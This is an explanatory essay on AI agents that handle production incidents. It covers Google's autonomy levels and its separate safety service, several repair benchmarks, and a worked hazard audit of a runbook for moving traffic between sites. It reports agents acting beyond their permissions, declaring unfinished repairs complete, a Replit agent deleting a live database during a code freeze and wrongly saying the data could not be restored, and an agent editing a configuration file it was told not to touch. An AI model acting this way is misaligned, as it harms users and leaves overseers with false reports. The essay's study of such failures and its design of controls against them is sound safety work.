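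Suppose an online shop's checkout starts to fail. The alert shows only that more than 5 per cent of requests return errors. The agent reads the logs, lists recent changes and checks the other services that the checkout depends on. It then forms a hypothesis, perhaps that a release ten minutes earlier broke the payment service, and looks for evidence against it.

Next the agent chooses one of the actions that its operators permit. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of such systems, separates low-risk actions, which engineers can reverse by a well-tested method, from high-risk ones such as permanent changes to a configuration. Here the agent would roll back the release, by itself or once a person approves. It then checks whether the errors stop. If they continue, it tries another explanation or hands over to an engineer, ideally with a record of everything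 it found and did.

Some companies have the agent investigate an incident and leave the decision about what to do to an engineer. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent used by the Amazon team that runs the servers behind the coding tool Kiro. At 2:33 one Sunday morning, an alarm went off because a model's answers were stalling partway through. In under 14 minutes, the agent narrowed the cause to a software bug or a change in capacity and recommended a next step. The engineer read the summary and made the decision. Reads make up 96.9 per cent of this agent's tool calls, so most of its mistakes only waste time.

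One alarm chosen for a company blog doesn't show how the agent usually performs. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, draws on incidents there and finds the company's Claude models excellent at searching logs but weak at telling a cause from a correlation. This weakness could easily lead to a wrong repair. For example, if a surge of users slows the database just after a release, the agent might blame the release and roll it back, which wouldn't fix the problem.

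### Google's levels of autonomy

Google engineers Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, in *AI in SRE*, describe a system that also acts. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping live services working.) Google divides autonomy into five levels:

| Level | Investigates | Approves the action | Carries it out | Manages a response of several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Person | Person | Person | Person |
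| L1, assisted | Machine | Person | Person | Person |
| L2, partial | Machine | Person | Machine | Person |
| L3, high | Machine | Machine | Machine | Person |
| L4, full | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine |

An agent starts at L2 and moves up only for specific, well-defined situations. To move up, it must perform well over time on past incidents for which human experts have verified the right response. Its answer must match that response exactly, including details such as which version of the software to restore, so "roll back" alone doesn't count.

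This is a strict test of whether the agent picks the right action, but it shows little about how bad the wrong ones are. Two agents might each match the experts in 95 of 100 incidents. If one agent's five misses are harmless restarts and the other's include shutting off a busy data centre, they should not have the same permissions.

Google's agent, AI Operator, responds to alerts before any person does. It runs several investigations in parallel, guided by examples of how experts handled similar incidents, and then chooses an action. An engineer has to accept its proposal for critical operations (L2), but it acts alone on minor incidents (L3). It then waits for a set period, and if the alert hasn't cleared, it investigates again and looks for a different remedy. When it can't find the cause, or the situation is outside its safe limits, it calls an engineer and posts its whole investigation.

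### The separate safety service

AI Operator cannot change a live service directly. It sends each request to a separate service, Actus, which offers a limited list of actions and turns the request into an exact plan. Before carrying out the plan, Actus does a dry run, which predicts its effects without changing anything. Actus also confirms beforehand that the action relates to an open incident, checks for other actions in progress and assesses the current risk.

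The risk of an action can change from hour to hour. For example, "draining" a group of servers, which means sending users' traffic elsewhere, is usually safe, but at a busy time the remaining servers may not be able to take the extra load. Google's tools therefore check the spare capacity and limit how fast such actions can happen, whether a person or an agent asks for them. If the risk looks high, Actus lowers an L3 request to L2 and asks an engineer. Engineers can also use a "Red Button" to pause all agent actions, block new ones or withdraw L3 permission everywhere.

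Separating the two systems is a good design because the capacity check still works when AI Operator's diagnosis is wrong. But a dry run is a kind of accident calculation and can miss effects its designers did not model. Lowering a request to L2 also assumes that an engineer can quickly spot a bad proposal during an incident, and Boeing's similar assumption about pilots was wrong.

AI Operator's final check is whether the alert has cleared, but this is only a proxy for a healthy service, as the pressuriser level at Three Mile Island was only a proxy for the amount of water in the reactor. Actus separately checks whether the action itself succeeded, but a restart can succeed and clear the alert while the fault remains.

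### Google's figures for faster repair

Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that two tools shortened the mean time to mitigate, the average time taken to stop an incident from harming users. A tool that suggests a likely cause shortened it by 10 per cent in a controlled comparison. Dashboards that assemble the evidence for each incident shortened it by about 44 per cent, but that figure covers only the incidents they support, which may be easier than the rest.

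Both tools are diagnostic aids, and people still decide what to do, so the figures do not measure AI Operator's performance. They also do not measure the harm from wrong actions, which an average can hide. Suppose that 100 incidents take 50 minutes each without a tool. With it, 99 take 25 minutes, but in the other one an engineer follows a wrong lead from the tool and shuts down healthy servers, and recovery takes 325 minutes. The average still falls to 28 minutes, a 44 per cent improvement, even though the tool contributed to the service's worst outage.

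Google says AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents, but does not report how often the system acted alone, how often it was wrong, what the wrong actions did or how many of them Actus stopped. An outsider would need this information to judge the system's safety.

### Benchmarks of diagnosis and repair

Researchers test agents by breaking a copy of an online service. In 2025, agents resolved only 11.4 per cent of the reliability scenarios in *ITBench*, an early benchmark. AIOpsLab, from the same year, also let agents repair a running system.

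The AIOpsLab and ITBench benchmarks both had weak tests of success. AIOpsLab accepted a repair if every service was up afterwards, and ITBench accepted one if the alert cleared. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) point out in *SREGym* that a simple program that kept restarting things could pass 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems without fixing the fault. In both benchmarks, an agent could also find the program causing the fault and switch it off.

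Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026), a newer version of ITBench, tests only diagnosis, using recorded data. When it appeared in May, every leading model scored below 50 per cent. By late November, GPT-5.6 Sol led with 56.2 per cent, followed by Step 5 Preview with 55.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 52.5, according to Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*.

Four other benchmarks from 2026 say more about action. Clark and colleagues gave agents 90 problems on live systems and scored diagnosis and repair separately. Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?*, asked models to diagnose 302 recorded incidents and choose a remedy for each. Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026), in *Incident-Arena*, tested ten models on 20 difficult repairs to realistic business software, 3,000 attempts in all. Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SRE-Marathon*,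 left agents in charge of a service for 90 minutes while about sixty faults came and went. The results cover different tasks and models, so comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows:

| Benchmark | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Actions outside the permitted or affected area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | 38 to 73% | 40 to 79% | Not scored |
| Qi and colleagues, strongest models | 91 to 99.7% named the right service | 37 to 60% chose a valid remedy | Not scored |
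| Fu and colleagues | Not scored | 26 to 59% | In 448 of 3,000 attempts |
| Tian and colleagues | 0 to 49% | 0 to 2.4% | 0 to 35% of actions |

Fu and colleagues have the newest repair results for the leading models. An attempt passes only if the service works under continuing traffic, the repair survives a restart or a repeat of the trigger, and the agent has stayed within its permissions. These are the averages over each model's settings for how long it reasons:

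| Model | Attempts that passed |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% |
| GLM-5.3 | 31% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 28% |
| Grok 4.7 | 26% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 26% |

At its best setting, GPT-6 Astra had a pass rate of about 64 per cent. More reasoning helped little overall. Among the eight models with five reasoning settings, the pass rate rose from 39 per cent at the lowest setting to 44 per cent at the highest, while the cost more than doubled. With only 20 tasks, the order of models with similar scores could easily change.

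### A correct diagnosis and a wrong action

In Qi and colleagues' study, the models that could look up similar cases still chose an invalid remedy in 39.5 to 62 per cent of the incidents they had diagnosed correctly. In one incident, a shopping-cart service stopped working because it could not find other services' network addresses. A restart would target the right service but would not fix the address lookup, so it would be an invalid remedy.

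The researchers also tested a fixed table that paired each type of fault with an action. When the table was used with the correct diagnosis, its action was valid about 60 per cent of the time, roughly as often as the best model's after a correct diagnosis. So knowing which service has failed, and how, is often not enough to choose a repair. The agent also needs details such as which setting to change and what limits apply. The true error rates may be somewhat lower, since the benchmark rejects any remedy not on its list, and some unlisted remedies might work.

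Clark and colleagues also found that agents sometimes repaired faults they had misdiagnosed, which bears on the dispute over whether reactor crews can act without a diagnosis. Repairs by the coding agent Claude Code worked 84 per cent of the time when its diagnosis was correct and 54 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Agents sometimes matched a symptom to a familiar fix, and sometimes noticed that the fault was still there and tried again. One agent, Stratus, made 3.8 attempts on average after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one. Each failed attempt changes a live service, and the benchmark does not count what those changes might break.

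Unrelated disturbances made diagnosis harder for every agent, because agents tended to pursue the first plausible anomaly. The agents also did badly on faults below the application level. When the researchers made a disk return errors, neither Stratus nor Claude Code proposed checking the disk in any run, and both blamed the application. An agent whose runbooks deal mostly with application faults might well make the same mistake.

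### Knowing when a repair is finished

In more than half of the attempts in Fu and colleagues' study, the agent made every change in the reference solution, yet 41 per cent of those attempts failed. In about half of these failures, the agent stopped too soon, either while a backlog of work was still draining or without cleaning up duplicate records left by the fault. In most of the others, the agent broke a safety rule, often because it kept adjusting settings that it had already corrected. Some agents, for example, fixed the limit on database connections and then raised it too far.

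On tasks with several faults, agents made only some of the necessary changes in 595 attempts. Only 15 of these attempts passed, but the agents declared 549 of the 595 complete. A runbook agent's report that an incident is over is therefore poor evidence, as is a check that only confirms the alert has cleared.

Agents that finished soon after their last correct change usually did better than those that kept working. This is consistent with the failures from stopping too soon, because an agent can leave a good fix alone and still watch the service until it recovers.

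### Damage from repairs

In 448 of the failed attempts, an agent made a change that the task did not permit. Where the researchers could identify the changed setting, it was usually in a different part of the system from the fault. Such a change is not always harmful, but on a live service it could cause a second incident with no obvious link to the first.

Fu and colleagues cite DBA-Bench, a benchmark of database repairs. Human administrators safely repaired the database in 93.4 per cent of its scenarios, while the best automated system did so in 17.9 per cent. Newer models may have narrowed that gap, but it is a reason not to assume that an agent only has to match a mediocre human standard.

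An agent can also complete a task unsafely. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study of 6,560 runs by agents that work with files and other office tools. In 66 per cent of the runs, the agent completed its task but also triggered a warning sign of unsafe behaviour that the researchers had defined in advance.

Tian and colleagues measured damage to users more directly, by comparing each run with one in which nobody intervened. One method left users with about 50 per cent more failed or slow requests than doing nothing when it used the model Kimi K2.5, but about 6 per cent fewer when it used GPT-5.6 Luna. People who change an agent's model therefore cannot rely on its old test results.

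### Many faults at once

Tian and colleagues also tested a runbook with fixed rules and no AI. It had the second-best overall score of the ten methods and the highest repair rate, though only 2.4 per cent, but it left the service slightly worse than if nobody had acted.

The low repair rates partly reflect the design of the test. On average, about six faults were active at once, and each disappeared after 4 to 12 minutes, so slower repairs received no credit. The researchers used fairly cheap models and spent less than $8 on each run. In shorter runs, one agent fully handled 17 per cent of faults when there were five and 7 per cent when there were ten, but none in the longer run. The shorter runs also differed in other ways, but they suggest that overlapping faults cause much of the difficulty.

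In one case, Claude Code clearly failed the timing test. A service was running the wrong version of its software and needed to be rolled back. Claude Code identified the service but first tried two useless configuration changes and a patch that the safety rules rejected. It did not try the rollback until two minutes before the fault was due to disappear, which was too late for the repair to take effect. Another agent, facing the same type of fault in a different application, rolled the software back about three minutes after the fault began, and the service recovered.

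### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

Most well-documented incidents involve agents that write software rather than agents that carry out runbooks. This may be because companies have only recently let runbook agents act alone, and few companies publish their failures. But a coding agent with access to a live system can do much the same damage as a runbook agent.

In July 2025 a Replit coding agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody was supposed to change the software. It had run commands without permission, according to *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026). The user, Jason Lemkin, reported that the agent also told him the data could not be restored, which was wrong. An engineer who takes over from an agent therefore needs an independent record of what happened as well as the agent's account.

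The same paper describes a developer who told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add new code to a live web service without modifying anything already there. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the service could not start. It also added a software library without checking that it would run on that system, which caused a crash and an emergency rollback. Removing the agent's permission to edit the configuration file would have helped, but rewording the instruction probably would not have, because it was already clear.

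Other reports are less detailed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* lists a forum post from May 2026 about an agent that wiped a database on the hosting service Railway in nine seconds. The post is weak evidence, but if the nine-second figure is correct, nobody could have intervened by hand. Clark and colleagues cite a March 2026 news report that Amazon had tightened its controls on code after several outages, one of which AI had caused. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use.

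### Amazon's October 2025 outage

The largest outage of the period was a failure of ordinary automation and involved no AI agent. On 19 and 20 October 2025, it disrupted Amazon's cloud services in northern Virginia for much of a day, and many websites and apps stopped working. According to Amazon's summary, the trouble began with the address records that other computers use to find its database service.

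Several copies of the same program kept these records up to date. One copy, which was running unusually slowly, checked that its set of addresses was newer than the one in use. Before it wrote that set, another copy installed an even newer one, which the slow copy then replaced with its older set. The other copy then deleted the older set in a routine clean-up, leaving the database service with no addresses. The automation could not recover from this state, and engineers had to correct the records by hand.

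A second automatic action made the recovery harder. Health checks removed servers that seemed to have failed, but some were working and just hadn't received their network settings yet. Engineers restored capacity by switching off the automatic removal.

An AI agent could repeat both mistakes. It may inspect a service, reason for several minutes and then act after the service's state has changed, so it needs to repeat the important checks immediately before acting. Actus partly addresses this by searching for other actions in progress. The health checks also gave a reading with two possible causes that need opposite responses, like the Fukushima valve logic that treated a power failure as a broken pipe.

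### Agents that work in teams

Some runbook agents delegate work to other agents. AI Operator, for instance, can start specialised agents for a deeper investigation. Extra agents can't be assumed to act as extra safety checks. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) found that agents in teams checked less and more often ignored or deflected problems than a single agent. Much of the difference was due to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent leaves a problem for the others. The tasks in the study came from software and consulting work.

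Naming one agent as safety lead reliably helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification, but group chats and mutual criticism did not. The result supports Google's use of fixed checks for capacity and rate limits, because these checks work the same way whether or not another agent is present. It also fits ONR's warning against counting several human checks as independent, since a second reviewer adds little if the first relies on the second.

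### AI in reactor control rooms

Research on AI for reactor procedures and control is at a much earlier stage. In *NuHF-Claw*, Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) describe a system that helps operators follow emergency operating procedures on digital screens. They tested it on a simulator of a Chinese gas-cooled reactor and did not deploy it in a working plant.

NuHF-Claw first classifies the accident from 33 plant readings. It then matches the written steps to the controls on the screen, while a computer model of a human operator predicts where a real operator might be slow or confused. The system also estimates the chance of human error. If the risk is above a set threshold, the system can only suggest an action, which a person must approve.

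Automatic classification may remove human errors in diagnosis, as the researchers argue, but it introduces the classifier's own errors. The system's help also depends on first identifying the accident, the weakness that symptom-based procedures were meant to avoid. A convincing trial would include false gauge readings and accidents absent from the classifier's training data, and would test real crews with and without the system.

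Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, went further and trained a small language model to choose control-rod movements itself. This work was also done entirely in simulation. The model received a target power and produced a single manoeuvre, which a reactor simulator carried out. With 1,000 training examples, it came within 1 per cent of the target in 6 per cent of trials. With 100,000 examples, it did so in 92 per cent of trials, and none missed by more than 10 per cent.

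That is a large improvement, but the task was an ordinary change of power in a reactor with no faults. Lee and colleagues say their results do not cover abnormal operation or faulty sensors, and they present the model as one possible component among other protections. Those omissions would matter most in an emergency, because the crew or the automatic system may have to act on a false reading. A model that generates its actions in this way would also be hard to reconcile with ONR's guidance that computerised procedures should make only deterministic decisions.

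## A worked audit of an AI agent's runbook

This audit applies the methods of high-hazard industries to an AI agent by analogy. The service, its runbook and their numbers are invented. Some of the methods may not carry over, because a web service can cause different kinds of harm than a reactor can, and engineers understand a web service's behaviour less well.

### Published attempts

Engineers have already applied parts of this method to computer operations. Several used system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis that grew out of work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The analyst lists each action that a person or program can take, then asks what happens if that action is missing, is wrong for the situation, comes at the wrong time, stops too soon, or goes on too long.

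In *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, Thomas, Klein and Holthaus (2026) worked through the rollback of a software release. Their responder is a human engineer, but an agent would face the same hazards. Rolling back is unsafe if the current version is not causing the errors, if the older version has a security flaw, or if the older version cannot read the database's current layout. They report that 26 hours of engineers' time exposed seven critical flaws in a design that was already approved and ready to ship.

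The blog Entropic Thoughts applied STPA to the automation behind Amazon's October 2025 outage and concluded that the method would have uncovered the problems beforehand. That is encouraging, but a hazard is much easier to find after it has caused an outage.

Two other papers deal with AI directly. *CAGE-1* (2026) is the closer of the two to this example in subject. It sets out controls for an agent that proposes to restart part of a live service, including an estimate of what the restart could affect and an approval for high-impact actions. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) is closer in form because it builds a safety case in the style of high-hazard industries, but it covers dangers such as an AI model that deceives its developers.

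### The service and its runbook

The service runs at three sites, A, B and C. Each site can carry 100 units of traffic, where a unit is 1,000 requests a second. The agent's runbook reads: "If more than 5 per cent of a site's requests fail for two minutes, move its traffic to the other sites. Close the incident when the alert clears."

When each site carries 60 units, emptying one raises the load on each of the other two to 90. At 80 units per site, the load rises to 120 and overloads both.

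Now suppose engineers install a faulty release at all three sites, and 8 per cent of requests fail at each. Each site is carrying 60 units. Site A's alert fires first, so the agent moves A's traffic to B and C, where users get the same errors. A's alert clears because A no longer receives any requests that could fail. The agent closes the incident, receives B's alert and moves B's traffic to C. The agent has followed its runbook exactly, but site C now receives 180 units and can serve only 100, so at least 44 per cent of requests fail.

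### What the safety case relies on

The service's safety case claims that users regain normal service within 15 minutes of a site failing, and it relies on the agent to move the traffic. That claim depends on three unwritten assumptions: the fault affects only one site, the other two are working, and they have room for the extra traffic.

The auditor therefore finds that the safety case credits the action too broadly. Its owners can fix this by listing the faults separately:

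- **One site fails while total traffic is at most 180 units.** The safety case credits moving the traffic. The remaining sites then carry at most 90 units each, which leaves them 10 to spare.
- **One site fails while total traffic is higher.** The safety case credits moving some of the traffic and turning the rest away, and it no longer promises normal service to everybody.
- **A release is faulty.** The safety case credits a rollback.

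ONR wants operating rules to use quantities that staff can readily measure, and to allow for measurement errors. "At most 180 units" meets the first requirement, but "enough spare capacity" does not. If the traffic meter can read 5 per cent low, the agent's limit should be about 171 units.

### What triggers the action

The auditor next lists the faults that could set off the alert at site A:

| Fault | Where errors appear | Effect of emptying A |
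|---|---|---|
| Power fault at A | A | Restores service |
| Faulty release at every site | A, B and C | Cures nothing and uses up spare capacity |
| Surge of users | A, B and C | Makes the overload worse |
| Broken monitor at A | A, falsely | Cures nothing and uses up spare capacity |
| Faulty release that has reached only A | A | Helps until the release reaches B and C |

The trigger is right for one of these five faults and briefly useful for another. A better trigger would require errors above 5 per cent at A and below 1 per cent at B and C, which rules out the faults that affect every site. It would still fire for a bad release that has reached only A. Companies often install releases in stages, so a bad one can look exactly like a local fault, and the agent should pause any release in progress before moving traffic.

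If the errors began with the release, the agent should propose a rollback. The rollback needs its own audit. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that when dozens of changes are made in quick succession, restoring an old version may also remove bug fixes and security patches.

To catch a broken monitor, the agent needs a second reading from a separate source, such as test requests sent from outside the site. An article by Google engineers for USENIX, a computing association, describes a 2021 outage that involved bad input data. A program that trimmed unused computing quotas received a figure far too low for a critical service and scheduled a matching cut. It waited several weeks to allow objections, but nobody received notice, and a significant outage followed. Engineers had paid much more attention to the program's calculation than to the data it used.

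The runbook also gives the agent no way to decline to act. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (Dai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) includes waiting, calling a person and deliberately doing nothing among the actions its system can choose. The repaired runbook should include all three, because when a faulty release is already running everywhere, leaving the traffic alone is better than moving it.

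### States in which moving traffic does harm

| Traffic before | Action | Traffic after |
|---|---|---|
| 60 on each of A, B and C | Empty A | 90 on each of B and C |
| 80 on each of A, B and C | Empty A | 120 on each of B and C |
| A is empty, 90 on each of B and C | Empty B | 180 on C |

At the busy load, the right choice also depends on how badly A is failing. If 8 per cent of its requests fail, users lose 6.4 units of service. Moving all of A's traffic would leave B and C with 240 units between them and capacity for only 200, so users would lose at least 40. If A has failed completely, users are losing 80 units, and moving its traffic could help, provided that B and C can turn away the excess without slowing down.

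They may not manage that, because overload can sustain itself. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated server that can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 9.5. Clients that get no answer within 9 seconds try again, up to three times. A 200-second surge to 20 requests a second filled the server's queue, which was still full 600 seconds after the surge ended because the retries kept adding work. Limiting arrivals to 8 a second let the server recover quickly.

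*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites research that classed at least 4 of 15 major Amazon cloud outages over a decade as failures of this kind. Agents may not recognise such failures. In Clark and colleagues' tests, no agent identified both of the interacting causes of a self-sustaining overload.

The repair is a separate program that calculates the load on each site after a proposed move and blocks the move if any site would exceed 90 units. At the busy load, the agent could move 20 of A's 80 units, 10 each to B and C. If A has failed completely, the program first makes B and C reject any load above 90 units each, then lets the agent move the traffic. Users then lose 60 units, instead of the 80 they would lose if no traffic were moved. *OpenKedge* (2026) describes a simulated test in which a similar check blocked an agent's proposal to shrink a group of servers at peak traffic.

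The check depends on the figure of 100 units for each site being correct. The auditor should ask when somebody last ran a site at that load, because when the company at Prairie Island tested the pipe, it found that the documented flow was wrong.

### Time with and without approval

The safety case allows 15 minutes from the start of the fault. The times below are in minutes:

| Step | Agent acts alone | Agent asks an engineer |
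|---|---|---|
| Errors last long enough to set off the alert | 2 | 2 |
| Agent investigates | 4 | 4 |
| Capacity check and dry run | 1 | 1 |
| Engineer wakes up and logs on | 0 | 5 |
| Engineer reads the proposal and approves it | 0 | 2 |
| Traffic moves | 3 | 3 |
| Margin for one failed attempt | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 13 | 20 |
| Result | Passes by 2 | Fails by 5 |

The company could page the engineer as soon as the alert fires. The engineer would then log on just as the dry run ended, and the total would fall to 15 minutes, leaving no margin. A better fix is to let the agent act alone only when one site has errors and total traffic is at most 180 units. In every other state, the agent would ask first, and the company would either revise the safety case to allow 20 minutes or pay for an engineer who is already awake.

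Approval is useful only if the engineer can spot a bad proposal within two minutes. The screen should show the error rate and predicted load at all three sites, taken directly from the monitoring system, because an engineer who sees only the agent's summary will probably repeat any mistake in it.

The four minutes for investigation also need evidence. In Clark and colleagues' tests, the average time to repair a fault ranged from about 6 to 22 minutes, depending on the agent and model, with runs that timed out counted as 30 minutes. Those repairs were more varied than moving traffic, so the figures don't apply directly here. An auditor should therefore time this agent on this task and use its slowest runs, as with reactor crews.

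### Other automation at the same moment

Suppose one agent looks after site A and another site B, and both sites develop local faults while each is carrying 60 units. Each agent calculates that emptying its own site would leave 90 units on each of the others. Both calculations are correct, but if both agents act, site C ends up carrying 180.

A single program should therefore approve all traffic moves and reserve the capacity for each one before considering the next. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses a lock that lets only one of its agents change the system at a time, but acknowledges that its safety guarantee assumes nobody else is making changes. A lock can't stop a program that doesn't use it, so the auditor should search the access records to find every program that can change a site's traffic or capacity.

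The audit is likely to find a conflict with the autoscaler, which adds servers when a site is busy and removes them when it is idle. After the agent moves all traffic off site A, the autoscaler might cut A's capacity from 100 units to 30 within half an hour. If it does, A will fail when the agent sends 60 units of traffic back. The autoscaler should not change a site's capacity while its traffic is elsewhere.

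Automation can also block a repair. Thomas and colleagues list several reasons a rollback command might not take effect, including a freeze on all changes, a rule against the older version, and a competing rollback that takes priority. If the safety case relies on a rollback to fix faulty releases, somebody has to check that it works during a freeze.

### Stopping and undoing the action

*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives draining a reversibility score of only 0.20 out of 1, based on 30 recoveries that people had labelled, even though sending traffic back to A takes one command. Restoring an old configuration scored 0.90.

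Undoing a traffic move can come too late to prevent overload. When 120 units arrive at a site that can serve 100, the queue grows by 20,000 requests every second. After 45 seconds, a new request waits 9 seconds, which is how long the clients in Alvaro and colleagues' example waited before giving up and trying again. Moving the traffic back takes three minutes. The agent's ability to undo the move therefore cannot count in the audit as protection against overload, and the capacity check has to work the first time.

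An emergency stop has a similar problem. If an engineer pauses the agent when A is half empty at the busy load, B and C are left at exactly 100 units each. Like Safe Park at Torrance, this is an intermediate state that nobody has analysed.

The fix is to move the traffic in five one-minute steps. After each step, a program checks response times at B and C and returns to the previous step if they have risen too far. The emergency stop does the same. This takes five minutes instead of three, which uses up the two spare minutes in the timing test. If the company wants any slack, it has to speed up the investigation.

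The agent also needs a limit on repetition. Once it has emptied one site, it should need a person's approval to empty another. In the example of the faulty release, this rule alone would have kept site C from receiving 180 units. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes similar limits on how often a network-repair agent can act and how many devices it can affect at once.

Chen and colleagues built a more general undo. Their system records the state of the service, runs at most 20 commands, and restores the recorded state if a severity score is worse than before. In their example of emptying a server, the score rises from 12 to 18 before it falls to 9. The rule allows this temporary rise because it compares only the scores before and after the commands. That is reasonable for many repairs but risky here, because a short overload can start a lasting one. Chen and colleagues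 also concede that perfect undo is still difficult in practice.

### Changes that reopen the audit

A new AI model, a reworded prompt or a new tool can change what the agent does. The audit also depends on the sites' capacity, the clients' retry settings, the release system and every other program that moves traffic. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool that performs hazard analysis. The hazards the paper identifies include results that came from different model versions without notice, and governing rules that changed between runs.

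The remedy is to store the audited versions and settings with the agent's permissions. A separate program compares them with the current ones whenever the agent asks to act. If anything differs, the agent must ask an engineer before acting until the tests pass again. This is a fast, automatic form of the change control used at reactors.

Traffic growth can make a claim in the safety case false without anybody editing anything. If each site carries 50 units at its busiest hour and traffic grows by 3 per cent a month, the load per site passes 60 in the seventh month. The capacity check would still prevent an overload, but by refusing the action that the safety case credits. The claim of normal service within 15 minutes would be false at busy times, even though every program was working correctly. Somebody should compare peak traffic with the 180-unit limit every month.

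### Replays, dry runs and fault injection

Replaying past incidents tests the agent's decisions on real data. Google runs such tests every night on recent incidents. For this runbook, the most useful replays are incidents in which moving traffic would have been wrong, because they test whether the agent declines to do so. However, a recording only covers the actions taken at the time. If the engineer on duty rolled back a release, it contains no data on what would have happened if the agent had emptied a site instead.

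Cai and colleagues' system does a dry run of each proposed action on a small model of the service, using the last five minutes of measurements. They compared four methods on a demonstration social network, with five kinds of fault and 100 trials of each:

| Method | Service recovered | Healthy services damaged | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model acts freely | 64% | 25.6% | 0% |
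| Fixed runbook | 66% | 19.8% | 0% |
| AI model chooses from five kinds of action | 78% | 14.2% | 0% |
| The same, with simulation and approval of risky actions | 87.4% | 5.2% | 35% |

Simulation added about 8 seconds to each action, a small delay given how much it reduced damage. But it follows the effects for only 60 simulated seconds, so it would miss an autoscaler that shrinks site A half an hour later. It would also approve emptying A during a faulty release at a load of 60, because 90 units on each remaining site is harmless. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that an action that looks safe but is aimed at the wrong service can still go ahead.

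Their rule for requiring approval has another weakness. An action's confidence score is

1 − (its predicted damage ÷ the worst predicted damage among the options) × (1 − its reversibility)

and the system acts alone if the score is at least 0.6. A drain that would do half as much damage as the worst option scores 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6 and passes. A dangerous drain can therefore pass because something even more dangerous is on the list. A fixed limit, such as 90 units per site, does not have this problem.

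Fault injection deliberately breaks a working copy of the service, so the agent's actions have real effects. Dai and colleagues did this on a demonstration ticket-booking system with 41 services. Actions failed or made things worse in 18.3 per cent of cases with a fixed runbook, and in 21.4 per cent with an AI model that had no risk check. Their own system reduced the rate to 11.2 per cent, still about one in nine, while passing 36.5 per cent of decisions to people.

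Google's *The intersection of STAMP/STPA and Chaos Engineering* (2026) combines hazard analysis with fault injection, and the audit above already lists faults to inject. Engineers should inject each one at loads of 60 and 80, and with two agents active. They should also repeat the tests on the copy with the capacity check switched off, the kind of comparison *R-BED* (2026) recommends for measuring how much a control contributes. If the agent overloads sites whenever the check is off, the service's safety depends entirely on the check.

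### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose that the agent moves traffic in 300 independent trials and never does harm. If its true rate of harmful actions were 1 per cent, the chance of such a clean run would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

or just under 5 per cent. A higher rate would make a clean run even less likely. The trials therefore bound the rate at about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. In general, the bound after n clean trials is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this shortcut to surgeons whose patients had not yet suffered a particular complication.

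| Clean trials | Upper bound on the harmful rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The bound is the highest rate reasonably compatible with the results, and the true rate may be far lower. But 1 per cent may still be too high. At that rate, an agent that moves traffic 200 times a year would do harm twice a year on average, which is unacceptable if each mistake takes down all three sites. A single harmful action in the 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6 per cent.

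The calculation requires the trials to be independent and to resemble the incidents the agent will face. Real incidents can break both assumptions. Replaying 30 incidents ten times each produces 300 trials, but these contain much less information than 300 different incidents. If the agent behaves the same way on every replay, they count as only 30 trials, and the bound is 9.5 per cent. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) makes the same point about AI companies' published results, some of which count repeated attempts at one task.

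The mix of incidents matters just as much. If only 5 per cent of the trials, or 15, took place at the busy load and all were clean, the upper bound on the harmful rate at that load is still 18 per cent. Moving traffic is most dangerous at that load, so engineers should test it separately, with 300 trials of its own if the agent is to act alone there.

Clean results from live service can also mislead when a person has been screening the agent's actions. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) criticises a rule that let an agent act alone after a person had approved ten of its actions in a row. If the reviewer was rejecting the bad proposals, the clean record is evidence of the reviewer's judgement rather than the agent's. Ten trials are also far too few, as the table shows.

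The capacity check doesn't need statistical evidence because it is an ordinary program that always gives the same answer for the same loads. Engineers can try every combination of loads from 0 to 100 in steps of 5 at three sites, with each site in turn as the one to empty. A computer can check all 27,783 cases in seconds. This shows that the calculation is right, but not that the loads it receives are accurate.

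### Objections to the analogy

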